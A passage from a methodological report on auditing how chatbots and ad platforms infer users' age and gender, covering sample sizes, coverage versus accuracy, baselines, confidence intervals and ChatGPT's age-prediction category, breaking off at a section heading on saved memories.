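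Parents are the best second source for a minor's age. Common Sense Media took each child's age and gender from the parent's screening answers and dropped cases where these were missing. Parents know less about what their children do online. CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* reports that in the Pew survey 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did. It therefore makes sense to ask both parent and child for the child's age, but to ask only the child, preferably out of the parent's sight, about gender, chatbot use and the birth date on the account. If the parent and child give different ages, at least one is wrong, so the share of pairs that disagree is a rough minimum for the error in the data.

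### Accounts with more than one user

When people share a chatbot account, an inferred age or gender can be right for one of them but wrong for another. Shared computers cause the same problem in audits of advertising profiles. If a 44-year-old woman asks ChatGPT for recipes at weekends and her 14-year-old son does his homework on the same account every night, an "under 18" label is wrong for her but right for her son, who uses the account most.

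Account sharing varies a lot between services. In Ofcom's 2024 survey, 93% of the children who used Snapchat had their own profile there, but only 67% of those who used YouTube did. Neither figure can be assumed to hold for chatbots, so the auditor has to ask: "In the past three months, has anyone else used this account? How old are they, and who uses it more?" The auditor should limit the main results to people who use their account alone and report shared accounts separately. Leaving out shared accounts would hide a real problem, since the woman in the example gets the teen version whatever the reason for the label.

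Other people have several accounts each. In the same survey, 23% of Instagram users aged 16–17 had more than one profile there. A teenager with a school account and a private one may have a different age category on each. The form should say which account to open, for example the one the participant used most in the past month. Otherwise, some participants will choose the account with the more interesting label.

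### How many people to recruit

The number of participants depends on how common the auditor expects the error to be and how precisely they want to measure it. For a simple random sample, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where *n* is the number of people, *p* the expected error rate, *d* the margin of error, and 1.96 the value that corresponds to 95% confidence. To measure an error rate of about 12% to within 3 percentage points, the auditor needs 1.96² × 0.12 × 0.88 / 0.03², or 451 people. With no idea what rate to expect, the safe choice is *p* = 0.5, which raises the number to 1,068.

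If the 12% is the share of minors that ChatGPT takes for adults, all 451 participants have to be minors. The auditor would need about 4,500 people to find that many in a general sample that was 10% minors. Recruiting minors as a separate group with its own target is much cheaper. Ofcom set a minimum of 50 children per age group on each platform, but with only 50 minors, a 12% error rate would have a margin of error of 9 points, so the true rate could be from 3% to 21%.

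The sample size for adults has to be calculated separately. If ChatGPT labels 1% of adults as minors, a margin of error of 3 percentage points is larger than the rate being measured. Estimating that rate to within half a percentage point takes 1,522 adults.

The mix of ages among the minors also affects the measured error rate, because 17-year-olds are probably harder to tell from adults than 13-year-olds are. Suppose ChatGPT fails to recognize 4% of those aged 13–15 as minors, and 24% of those aged 16–17. The error rate would be 12% in a sample with 40% of the minors in the older group and 8% in a sample with 20%, although the system is the same. The auditor should fix the share of each group in advance and report their error rates separately. If each rate needs a margin of error of 3 percentage points, the auditor should calculate the sample size for each group separately.

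The formula also assumes that every participant counts equally. Surveys usually weight their participants, counting some more than others so that the sample resembles the population, which makes the results less precise. For 1,458 teenagers, the formula gives a margin of error of at most 2.6 percentage points, but Pew Research Center reports 3.3 after weighting. Similar weighting in an audit would raise the required 451 participants to roughly 745.

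An auditor has to invite far more families than the number of usable readings needed. Pew sent 3,516 invitations and got 1,458 completed pairs, or 41%. At that rate, if half of the teenagers had a ChatGPT account they could open, an auditor would need to invite about 2,200 parents to get 451 usable readings, or about 3,600 to get 745.

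## Scoring right, wrong and missing inferences

For each participant, the system showed the right value, the wrong value or no value at all. The same counts of these three outcomes can give very different accuracy figures, depending on what the auditor divides by.

### Three figures from the same counts

*Coverage* is the share of participants for whom the system shows a value. *Accuracy when shown* is the share of shown values that match the self-report. The *overall share right* is the share of all participants for whom the system shows a correct value.

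coverage = shown values / participants

accuracy when shown = correct values / shown values

overall share right = correct values / participants

Multiplying the first two cancels out the number of shown values and leaves the third:

overall share right = coverage × accuracy when shown

If a chatbot shows an age category to 60 of 100 participants and gets 54 right, its coverage is 60%, its accuracy when it shows a category is 90%, and its overall share right is 54%. The 90% is useful to a user deciding whether to believe a label, while the 54% is useful to someone who wants to know what share of users the company has labelled correctly.

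Tschantz and colleagues found that, for logged-in users across the web, Google showed the right gender to 74%, the wrong gender to 8% and no gender to 18%. Google was therefore right for 90% (74/82) of the users to whom it showed a gender. The table gives the percentages of right, wrong and missing inferences for each comparison in which Google showed anything, along with those from the 2022 study by Reitinger and colleagues.

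| Survey and value | Coverage | Accuracy when shown | Overall share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, logged in: gender, Google services | 71% | 93% | 66% |
| 2014, logged in: gender, across the web | 82% | 90% | 74% |
| 2014, logged in: age, Google services | 76% | 88% | 67% |
| 2014, logged in: age, across the web | 82% | 80% | 65% |
| 2014, logged out: gender, across the web | 26% | 82% | 21% |
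| 2014, logged out: age, across the web | 21% | 50% | 11% |
| 2022: gender | 97% | 95% | 92% |
| 2022: age | 92% | 89% | 82% |

### Why the two Google studies seem to disagree

Reitinger and colleagues found that the inferences Google showed were 95% accurate for gender and 89% for age, and they call this result "much higher than previously reported". They say the earlier study found Google was never more than about 75% accurate, and they suggest that sample size, survey details or changes in Google's methods might explain the difference. But the 75% is a share of all users, including those for whom Google showed no inference, while the 95% and 89% count only the inferences it showed.

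If both studies use accuracy when shown, most of the gap disappears. Gender accuracy rises from 90% across the web to 95%, so the change of denominator accounts for about 16 of the 21 points between 74% and 95%. Age accuracy on Google services barely changes, from 88% to 89%. Only age accuracy across the web still differs more, rising from 80% to 89%, and Google may have improved there.

Comparing the overall shares right (74% and 92% for gender) isn't fair either, because the studies left out different people. Tschantz and colleagues kept participants who had opted out of personalised ads, whereas the later study dropped 42 of its 200 eligible participants because the extension had no settings data for them. Some of the 42 were probably signed out, like the 84 logged-out participants in the earlier survey. If we count everyone in each study, with the 42 as missing, the share right for gender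 is about 65% in the earlier study and 72.5% in the later one, and for age about 56% and 64.5%. Google still does better in 2022, but by eight or nine points instead of about 20.

### Why a value may be missing

A participant who reports seeing no value could be in any of four situations, and the auditor should count them differently.

| Reason | What the participant may see | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
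| The system made no inference | "Unknown", or an empty field on a working page | Missing |
| The company made an inference but hides it | The same | Missing, since the audit measures what the company shows |
| The participant opted out | A setting that is switched off | Missing if the claim is about all users; left out if it is about users with the setting on |
| The reading failed | An error message, a half-loaded page or a bad paste | Left out after a second attempt, with the number reported |

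An outsider usually can't tell whether a missing inference was never made or was made but hidden, but can work out how much hidden inferences could change the share that are right. Google showed no gender across the web to 18% of logged-in users. If it held a hidden guess for all of them, its overall share right could range from 74%, if every hidden guess was wrong, to 92%, if every one was right.

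Opting out is easier to identify, because the form can ask about it. In the 2014 survey, 39 logged-in participants saw "N/A" instead of a gender on Google services, but only 26 of all 481 participants had opted out there, so at least 13 of the "N/A" entries had some other cause. Counting both "N/A" and "Unknown" as skipped is reasonable for measuring coverage, but it hides why the inference is missing.

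Failed readings can be hard to classify too. Tschantz and colleagues excluded four participants for blocking cookies, but note that these could count as further cases of Google making no inference. How such cases are counted hardly changes the result when they are four people out of 485, but it does when they are 42 out of 200.

### Coverage by group

Missing values are rarely spread randomly across users. A system has less data on new accounts, light users and people who delete their history, and a cautious company will withhold the guesses it is least sure of. If values are missing for these reasons, the people without a value are harder to classify than the people with one, so accuracy among people with a value overstates how accurate the system would be if it had to guess for everyone.

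*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a system abstain when its confidence is low generally raises its average accuracy but can widen accuracy gaps between groups. The higher average can hide these gaps unless accuracy is also measured for each group.

Google's gender labels show how an overall figure can hide such differences. In 2014, the labels Google gave logged-in users across the web were right for about 75% of the women and 73% of the men, which looks like equal treatment. Tschantz and colleagues don't report coverage by gender, but their other counts are enough to work it out. Google labelled 130 people female, of whom about 119 were women and 11 were men. It labelled 195 people male, of whom about 21 were women.

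| Logged-in participants | Coverage | Accuracy when shown | Overall share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159 women | 88% | 85% | 75% |
| 238 men | 78% | 94% | 73% |

Google mislabelled women more often and left men unlabelled more often. These differences almost cancel out in the last column, so an auditor who published only that column would miss both. A report on a chatbot should at least give coverage by age, gender and length of use.

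### Baselines and balanced accuracy

Auditors also need to compare a score with a *baseline*, a simple rule such as always guessing the largest group. Of the 397 logged-in participants in 2014, 238 were men, so a system that labelled everyone male would have been right for 60% of them.

The baseline should cover the same people as the score it is compared with. Comparing Google's 90% accuracy on the genders it showed with the 60% baseline would be misleading, because the baseline labels everyone and Google labelled only some people. About 57% of the 325 people to whom Google showed a gender were men, so guessing "man" for all of them would have been right about 57% of the time, well below Google's 90%. Google's age labels for logged-out users do much worse. They were right 50% of the time when shown, about the same as the 49% from guessing 25–34 for every logged-out participant.

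Baselines matter even more for age categories. If 100 of 1,000 participants are minors, a chatbot that labels everyone "18 and over" is right for 90% of them and fails to identify a single child. *Recall* exposes this, because it is the share of a group that the system labels correctly:

recall for a group = correct values in the group / people in the group

*Balanced accuracy* is the unweighted average of the groups' recalls. The chatbot in the example has a recall of 100% for adults and 0% for minors, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that balanced accuracy, unlike plain accuracy, does not depend on the mix of groups in the sample. With *n* groups, any system that guesses without information has an expected balanced accuracy of 1/*n*, so the baseline is 50% for two groups and 33% for three.

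If some users have no inferred age or gender, the auditor has to say whether recall covers everyone in the group or only those with an inferred value. The first counts missing values as failures, and the second measures how accurate the existing labels are. Both are useful, but mixing them would repeat the confusion between the two Google studies.

Recall also differs from *precision*, the share of people given a label for whom it is correct. In 2014, Google labeled six logged-in participants as 65 or over across the web, but only one was that old. Precision depends heavily on how common each group is among users. Suppose a chatbot identifies 90% of minors and wrongly labels 2% of adults as under 18. If a tenth of its users are minors, 83% of its "under 18" labels are correct. The share falls to 31% if one user in a hundred is a minor. An auditor who recruits extra minors therefore can't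 assume the sample's precision holds for all users.

Some studies report an *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall, and average it across groups in proportion to their size. This weighted F1 can be high even when the system does poorly on a smaller group. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, a language model guessed gender from ChatGPT histories with a weighted F1 of 0.76, yet it misclassified half of the women as men. Opitz also shows that weighted F1 can fall when a system corrects a mistake, which is a good reason to report each group's recall instead.

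### Intervals for small groups

A recall for a small group needs a confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. The textbook formula is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the measured share and *n* is the number of people. It fails when *p* is 0 or 1 because the interval then has zero width. In the 2022 study, Google's age band was right for all 13 participants aged 55–64, so the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 13 people are too few to rule out errors.

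The Wilson interval avoids this. With *z* = 1.96 as before, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the 13 participants, the confidence interval runs from 77% to 100%. In the youngest group, Google was right about 21 of 29 people, which gives an interval of 54% to 85%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested formulas for these intervals on simulated results. With 100 cases in each test, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer cases. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

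Confidence intervals also help compare studies. When a gender was shown, the Wilson interval for its accuracy is 86% to 93% in the 2014 survey and 91% to 98% in the 2022 survey. These intervals overlap, so the five-point rise that remained after correcting the denominator may be mostly chance.

Google labelled none of the four non-binary participants in the 2022 study correctly. The Wilson interval for its true rate of correct labels has an upper limit of 49%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which is exact but often wider than necessary, has an upper limit of about 60%. If Google were right about 60% of non-binary users, it would still be wrong about four in a row 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). The numbers alone therefore don't rule out that Google is right about most non-binary users.

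The page had only two gender labels, so the true rate of correct labels for participants of any other gender had to be zero. In such a case, the auditor should report that the page has no correct value for these participants, and give intervals only for groups that the system could have labelled correctly.

### Fixing the scoring rules first

The 2022 study also shows how much reported accuracy depends on the scoring rules. Reitinger and colleagues report 95% accuracy for gender. Counting the two participants whose label switched as errors would have lowered it to 94%. Leaving out the four non-binary participants would have raised it to 98%, and counting the 42 people without settings data as missing would have lowered it to 72.5%. Each of these rules is defensible, so an auditor who chooses among them after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the result they want.

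The auditor should therefore write down the rules before opening the data. The rules should cover each reason for a missing value, labels that change between readings, participants whose gender or age has no matching label, and shared accounts. They should also specify the main statistic, the groups, the baseline and any pass threshold. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) sets out a similar reporting standard for studies that use language models as judges. The standard includes accuracy on the cases where the judge reached a decision, the share of cases with a decision, and simple baselines. If researchers adjusted their method during the study, it also requires them to repeat the chosen comparison on data they had set aside.

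### Correcting for wrong self-reports

So far, the scoring has treated every self-report as true. With two categories, the auditor can correct for the share that are wrong. Let *a* be the system's true accuracy when shown, *e* the share of self-reports that are wrong, and *p* the share of shown values that match the self-report. A match happens when both are right or when both are wrong, because with only two categories two wrong answers must agree:

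*p* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

Solving for *a* gives

*a* = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

If 90% of age categories match and 2% of self-reports are wrong, the true accuracy is 0.88/0.96, or about 91.7%. The formula is a special case of a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the general version to language models that grade answers, with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the sample and the estimates of the judge's error rates.

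The corrected accuracy depends on *e*, the share of self-reports that are wrong, which the auditor rarely knows well. If 90% of the chatbot's inferences match the self-reports, assuming that 5% of self-reports are wrong raises the corrected accuracy to 94.4%, and assuming 10% raises it to 100%. A company could therefore dismiss an unfavourable audit just by insisting that many participants lied. The auditor should choose *e* from outside evidence before scoring, and publish the uncorrected figure too.

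The formula also holds only if self-report errors are independent of the system's errors. In the earlier example of an adults-only panel whose 1,000 members included ten 17-year-olds who had lied about their age, the auditor measured an error rate of 1.9%. With *e* = 0.01, the correction lowers this to 0.9%. The true rate is 1.1%, since the system mislabelled ten adults and one of the 17-year-olds. The corrected rate is slightly too low because the system was wrong about one in ten of the participants who lied but only about one in a hundred of the rest.

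Dependence distorts the accuracy estimate more when one false statement causes both errors. A 15-year-old who told OpenAI that she was 19, and tells the auditor the same, may have a wrong label that matches her self-report, and the auditor then counts the label as correct. If every false self-report matched a wrong label in this way, the true accuracy in the example with 90% of matches would be 88%, lower than the uncorrected figure. If false self-reports never coincided with wrong labels, it would be 92%. Without the independence assumption, the auditor can conclude only that the true accuracy lies between *p* − *e* and *p* + *e*. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) likewise derives upper and lower bounds on a classifier's error rate for cases where independence fails.

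In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) simulated two methods for correcting recall, and its counterpart for healthy patients, when the reference standard contains errors. One method worked well when the errors were independent, but both failed when they were clearly correlated. Even the better method could produce impossible values when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the disease. When 1% had it, the method's average estimate of recall was in the trillions. An auditor with few minors in the sample would face the same problem when correcting recall for minors. Better age data, for example from parents, would help more than a correction formula.

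With more than two categories, such as age bands, a wrong inference and a wrong self-report may not match, so the formula above doesn't apply. If they never match, *p* = *a*(1 − *e*), and the true accuracy is the measured accuracy divided by 1 − *e*.

### When auditors have to guess

Some auditors have no self-reports and infer people's demographics themselves, for instance gender from first names, so they have to deal with their own errors as well as the system's. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, studied how the auditor's errors affect tests of whether a platform shows ads unequally, in which the auditor runs two ads for the same audience at the same time and compares who sees them. They proved that, under their model of ad delivery, these errors make a real skew look smaller and don't create one where none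 exists.

When an auditor guesses users' gender, some people end up in the wrong group, which makes the difference between the groups look smaller. Suppose a chatbot gives a certain piece of career advice to 30% of women and 20% of men, and an auditor sorts the users by first name, with 10% of each resulting group misplaced. The measured rates would be 29% and 21%, so the gap would shrink from ten points to eight, and a small study might no longer detect it. Finding no difference in such an audit is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Imana and colleagues correct for the shrinkage using the error rates of the auditor's guesses, but estimating those rates requires a sample of people whose true demographics are known.

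## Auditing the age category a chatbot assigns to an account

ChatGPT's age category is the closest chatbot equivalent to the age and gender shown on Google's old settings page. An auditor can compare it with a self-report in the same way, but the displayed category may not come from a prediction, and the user can't see whether it does.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI began adding age prediction to ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals that include the account owner's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day it is used, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's current help page adds the general topics people talk about. Neither page gives the weight of each signal. OpenAI also keeps refining the model as it learns which signals improve accuracy, so audits from March and October may have tested different systems.

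According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places people in ChatGPT for Teens, the restricted under-18 version launched that August, if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Adults placed there by mistake can verify their age through Persona, an outside company that checks a selfie, an identity document or both. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account. When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it defaults to the safer experience.

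To read the result, a participant opens Settings, then Account, then Age. The entry shows whether ChatGPT treats the account holder as under 18 or as 18 and over. The participant can't edit the birth date there.

### What the Age entry leaves out

OpenAI does not document an equivalent of Google's "Unknown" for the Age entry. If every account shows one of the two categories, coverage is 100% however much information the system has about the user, and accuracy among accounts that show a category equals accuracy across all accounts.

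OpenAI may record "under 18" in cases where Google would have left the entry blank. Suppose the model is unsure about 300 adults and 100 minors, and OpenAI gives all 400 the safer version. If their Age entries are also set to "under 18", an auditor will record 300 mistakes and 100 successes, although the system made no real guess about anyone. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the entry follows the default, so an auditor can't treat every "under 18" as a confident prediction.

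The settings may also display something that the help page doesn't describe. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI introduces age prediction for ChatGPT safety controls* (2026) reproduces a post from the day after the launch, with a screenshot of the settings for an account that "needs age verification or date of birth". The participant form should therefore offer "something else" and "I can't find an Age entry" as well as the two categories, with space to copy the exact words.

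New accounts pose another problem because a prediction can take up to two weeks, OpenAI told Axios (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). In the meantime, users get some added content protections, but weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. The help page mentions no category for this waiting period, so a week-old account might well show "18 and over" only because its owner entered an adult birth date.

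Even on an old account, the category can be based on a stated, verified or predicted age. A 40-year-old who gave her real birth date and sees "18 and over" cannot tell whether the model predicted her age group correctly. It may have classified her as an adult, or OpenAI may have stopped running it because she had verified her age.

Persona passes OpenAI either a date of birth or an age prediction, so even a verified age category may rest on an estimate. Persona bases that estimate on different evidence from what OpenAI uses for its own. The form should ask participants who have verified their age whether they used a selfie or a document.

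### Sorting participants by the birth date they gave OpenAI

An auditor can detect a prediction when it contradicts the birth date the participant gave OpenAI, because without a prediction the auditor would expect the category to match that date. The possible combinations for participants who have never verified their age are as follows.

| Birth date given to OpenAI | Age entry | What the auditor can conclude |
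|---|---|---|
| Adult | Under 18 | The system overrode the date, through a prediction or the default for uncertain cases |
| Adult | 18 and over | Nothing about the prediction, which may have agreed with the date or not yet have happened |
| Under 18 | Under 18 | Nothing about the prediction, since the stated age is enough |
| Under 18 | 18 and over | Unexpected; ask about an 18th birthday, a forgotten verification or a misremembered date |
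| None, or the participant doesn't know | Either | The category may come from a prediction, a default or a forgotten date |

The self-report then shows whether an override was right. If the participant is 15, the system caught a false birth date, but if she is 40, it wrongly flagged an adult. If a 15-year-old gave an adult birth date and the system assigned the category "18 and over", it missed a minor.

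Only people who gave an adult birth date can test the prediction, and including the others inflates the score. In a hypothetical audit of 400 minors, 250 gave OpenAI their real birth date and 150 claimed to be adults. The Age entry shows "under 18" for all 250 who gave their real date and for 60 of the others, so ChatGPT's category is right for 310 of the 400, or 77.5%. A system with no age prediction that accepted every stated birth date would have been right for 62.5%. The prediction caught 60 of the 150 minors who claimed to be adults, or 40%.

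The category implied by the stated birth date is therefore the proper baseline for this audit. The two results worth publishing are the share of falsely registered minors the system catches and the share of truthfully registered adults it flags as minors. Measuring the first requires recruiting many minors. With 150 falsely registered minors, a result of 40% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. In Ofcom's 2024 survey, 22% of children had at least one adult profile on social media. If false adult dates were equally common on ChatGPT, the auditor would have to recruit about 680 minors to find 150 who had registered falsely.

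### Reading the entry over several weeks

Because OpenAI's predictions can change, a single reading is a poor basis for judging them. A reading at recruitment, followed by weekly readings for a month, would cover the two-week waiting period with some margin. Accounts less than two weeks old at the first reading belong in a separate group, because OpenAI may have only their owners' stated age.

Repeated readings still miss mistakes that users corrected before the audit began. An adult placed in the teen version has a reason to verify their age, which changes the entry to "18 and over". Suppose the system flagged 450 of 9,000 adults as teens, and 300 of those 450 have already verified their age. The auditor finds 150 adults in the wrong category and reports a false-flag rate of 1.7%, when the system flagged 5%. Dropping verified accounts from the sample doesn't help, because it removes the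 people who were mislabeled and then corrected the error. Misses don't disappear in the same way, because a 15-year-old whom ChatGPT treats as an adult has little reason to complain.

Auditors can recover some of the lost cases from OpenAI's notices. When an updated prediction moves an account out of the adult version, the owner receives an email and a prompt in ChatGPT. The form can ask participants to search their inbox for that email and enter its date. People placed in the teen version from the start may never have received the email, so the count will still be a minimum.

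Participants should read the entry in a web browser and go by the category, not by whether a "Verify age" option appears. In late 2026, a fault in the mobile apps displayed that option to people who could not use it, and a hurried participant might mistake it for a sign that their age is in doubt.

It is also worth checking whether ChatGPT acts on the category it displays, since nobody could be sure of this with Google's page. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a risk assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, accounts in the teen version have a "Reduce sensitive content" setting that the teenager can't switch off. If a participant's Age entry reads "18 and over" but that setting is locked, either the change is delayed or ChatGPT is using a hidden category. OpenAI says that changes after verification can take a short time to apply, so checking again a few days later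 should show which explanation is right.

### What moved the account

Suppose a 16-year-old registered as an adult, and her Age entry now reads "under 18". OpenAI has inferred something about her that she did not tell it at sign-up, but the entry doesn't show whether the inference came from her conversations with ChatGPT.

A teenager might ask ChatGPT for help with algebra at four in the afternoon, on an account she opened in September. If the model classifies her as a minor, the auditor can't tell whether it relied on the topic, the hour, the age of the account, or some combination. A bigger sample won't separate these signals, because teenagers who write about school also tend to write after school. Asking participants when they use ChatGPT won't separate them either, since the auditor doesn't know how OpenAI measures times and patterns of use or how the model combines them. And if she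 once wrote "I'm 16" in a chat, she disclosed her age, so the override may not have required any inference from her choice of topics.

An experiment could test whether the content of conversations affects the age category. The auditor would open pairs of accounts on the same day with the same adult birth date, use both at the same hours, and write about teenage subjects on one and adult subjects on the other. If 12 of the 30 accounts with teenage subjects moved to "under 18" and only two of the 30 with adult subjects did, the content must have affected the category. The auditor would still not know why OpenAI flagged any particular real teenager.

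The Youth AI Safety Institute has done about half of this experiment. In its tests after the August launch, testers playing young adolescents used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing a parent to drive them places. They also said they were 13. ChatGPT never moved the accounts into the teen version, although some of its replies gave the user's age as 13.

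OpenAI responded that the group's testing did not reflect how its safeguards work in practice. On age prediction, Fried reports, the company said it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a user's stated age, and noted that a prediction can take two weeks. Not acting on one sentence makes some sense, since an adult may type "I'm 13" in a joke or a short story. That reasoning is less convincing when a user has talked consistently about middle school for a week. But the test stopped after seven days, so it can't show whether the system was slow or would never have caught these users. Repeating the test for a month could show which was true.

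Counting prompts also overstates the size of the test. Each account gets one category, so the sample size is the number of accounts. If there were five accounts and none switched category, the 95% Wilson interval for the true detection rate would extend from 0 to 43%. The lack of twin accounts matters less, because there was no switch to explain.

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates. The funding is less of a concern here because the group rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

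The testers' results show that a chatbot's replies are a bad guide to the account's category. The model that writes the answers can respond to "I'm 13" at once while the system that sets the category does nothing. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) similarly found that chatbots recognised children without acting on it. The researchers ran 1,050 automated conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity between December 2025 and January 2026, asking each chatbot to estimate the user's age. In single-topic conversations where the supposed child disclosed an age, birthday or school grade, the chatbots named an age under 13 in 93% of cases. None of them blocked a user they had placed under 13, although the companies' policies bar such children or, in Google's case, require a parent's consent.

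That study used the chatbots logged out, so there was no account category to change and it can't test OpenAI's age prediction. But it does give auditors a reason not to rely on ChatGPT's answer to "Do you think I'm an adult?" In one conversation, ChatGPT first accepted that a user was five, then said 16 when asked for an estimate.

### How often the category is wrong

The only widely circulated error rate, 12% for minors misclassified as adults, comes from a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* gives it as roughly 12% of cases "at times", and Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* repeats it without that qualification. Neither article explains which months the figure covers, how many people OpenAI tested or how it knew their real ages.

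The phrase "12% of cases" most naturally means 12% of minors, and can hardly mean 12% of all users. The Decoder puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, and OpenAI claimed over a billion weekly users in total by September, so minors make up a tenth of users or less. If 12% of all users were minors mistaken for adults, the system would have misclassified more minors than it has.

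How well the prediction works depends on whether the 12% miss rate covers teenagers who gave their real age, because they go into the teen version without any prediction. If it does, and half of all minors had registered truthfully, the miss rate would be 24% among the other half, the only ones the prediction could help.

The same uncertainty may explain how OpenAI's system could miss only 12% of minors even though the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers never triggered a switch. An account with an adult birth date and a week of activity is probably among the hardest cases. The system could miss every such account and still miss no more than 12% of minors overall, provided that those accounts belonged to at most 12% of minors and it caught all the others.

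There is no figure for the opposite mistake, treating adults as teens. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers had been placed in the teen version, and quoted users who objected to sending a selfie to get out. These complaints show that the mistake happens, but they can't be used to calculate its rate, because adults who didn't notice or didn't mind never complained, and nobody counted the adults whom ChatGPT classified correctly.

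OpenAI's launch post, help page and August announcement contain no error rates. The company has started publishing under-18 evaluations with its new models, but these test how a model answers teenagers on subjects such as self-harm, not whether OpenAI can identify them. When the teen version came out, Torney and Radesky listed detecting teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age among the open questions in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. The 12% figure is still the best public number, but it is old enough that OpenAI may have changed the model several times since.

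The table assumes that it still holds and applies it to 10,000 users, a tenth of whom are minors. The table also assumes that the system wrongly flags 5% of adults, a figure made up for the example.

| | Category: under 18 | Category: 18 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Adults | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,330 | 8,670 | 10,000 |

ChatGPT fails to put 120 minors in the under-18 category and wrongly puts 450 adults in it. These adults make up 34% of the 1,330 people in the category. ChatGPT misclassifies adults at less than half the rate of minors, but adults account for most of the errors because there are nine times as many of them.

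People with different interests could describe this system accurately in very different ways. A children's charity could say that it misclassifies 12% of minors. An annoyed subscriber could say that a third of the people in teen mode are adults. OpenAI could say that its categories are right for 94.3% of users, or that 98.6% of the accounts it treats as adult belong to adults. The 94.3% figure is the least informative, because labelling everybody an adult would score 90%. An auditor should publish the whole table so that readers can work out whichever figure they need.

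OpenAI could also catch more minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but it would then flag more adults. If a stricter setting halved the miss rate to 6% and doubled the false-flag rate to 10%, the system would catch another 60 minors and wrongly restrict another 450 adults. Adults would then be nearly half of everyone in the under-18 category. An audit can count these errors, but whether the change is worthwhile also depends on how much the adult version harms a 15-year-old and how much of a burden a selfie is for an adult.

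### Age estimation at other companies

Auditors can compare stated and displayed ages only if a company both predicts age and shows the user the result. ChatGPT's competitors announced several kinds of age estimation in 2025, but in those announcements none of them promised an entry like ChatGPT's, where users can see the result.

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would stop people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations. It would identify them by combining its own age model with outside tools, including Persona. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* notes that the company has not disclosed further details. An auditor can use access to open-ended chat as a proxy for the age category assigned to an account. If a 16-year-old whose account has an adult birth date can still start an open-ended chat, the system has failed to identify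 a minor. An adult who can't start one may have been wrongly classified as a minor, once the auditor has ruled out a technical fault or a ban for another reason.

Google predicts users' ages, but mainly from their use of products other than its chatbot, Gemini. The company said in July 2025 that it would estimate the ages of US account holders from signals such as their searches and the categories of YouTube videos they watch, and would notify people it took for minors. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* classes OpenAI's and YouTube's systems as age inference from behaviour, as distinct from estimation from a face or an email address. For a chatbot audit, the similarity is limited, because a notice from Google could confirm that the company had inferred someone's age, but the inference might be based on years of watching videos, without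 any data from Gemini.

Auditing Meta's best-known system has the same drawback, because the result would describe Instagram rather than Meta's chatbot. In April 2025 the company said it was using AI to look for teenagers on Instagram who had listed an adult birthday, and moving the accounts it suspected into restricted Teen Accounts. An auditor could ask participants for the birthday on their profile and check whether their account had become a Teen Account, which is almost the same design as the ChatGPT audit. But Meta AI can use the age in a person's profile, so a teenager may get cautious answers from it simply because they listed their real age.

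Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude, so it has no teen version. In December 2025 it said that it flags users who identify themselves as minors in a chat, closes accounts that it confirms belong to minors, and was developing a classifier for subtler signs in conversation. Of the four companies, Anthropic described the method closest to inferring age from what people write. That method is also the hardest to audit with self-reports, because the visible outcome of a correct detection is a closed account. An auditor who recruits people with working Claude accounts will reach only minors whom Anthropic missed and adults whose accounts it left open. To find the others, the auditor would have to ask potential participants whether they have ever lost an account, and would need to see the closure notice to tell whether age was the reason.

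## Checking saved memories and exported data

ChatGPT's age category has only two possible values, but some chatbots also keep written notes about the user between conversations. Such a note, called a *saved memory*, might read "User is a 34-year-old woman". An auditor can compare this with a self-report as easily as a value on a settings page, but it is harder to find out whether the chatbot inferred the detail or recorded what the user had said.

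### How ChatGPT writes and displays memories

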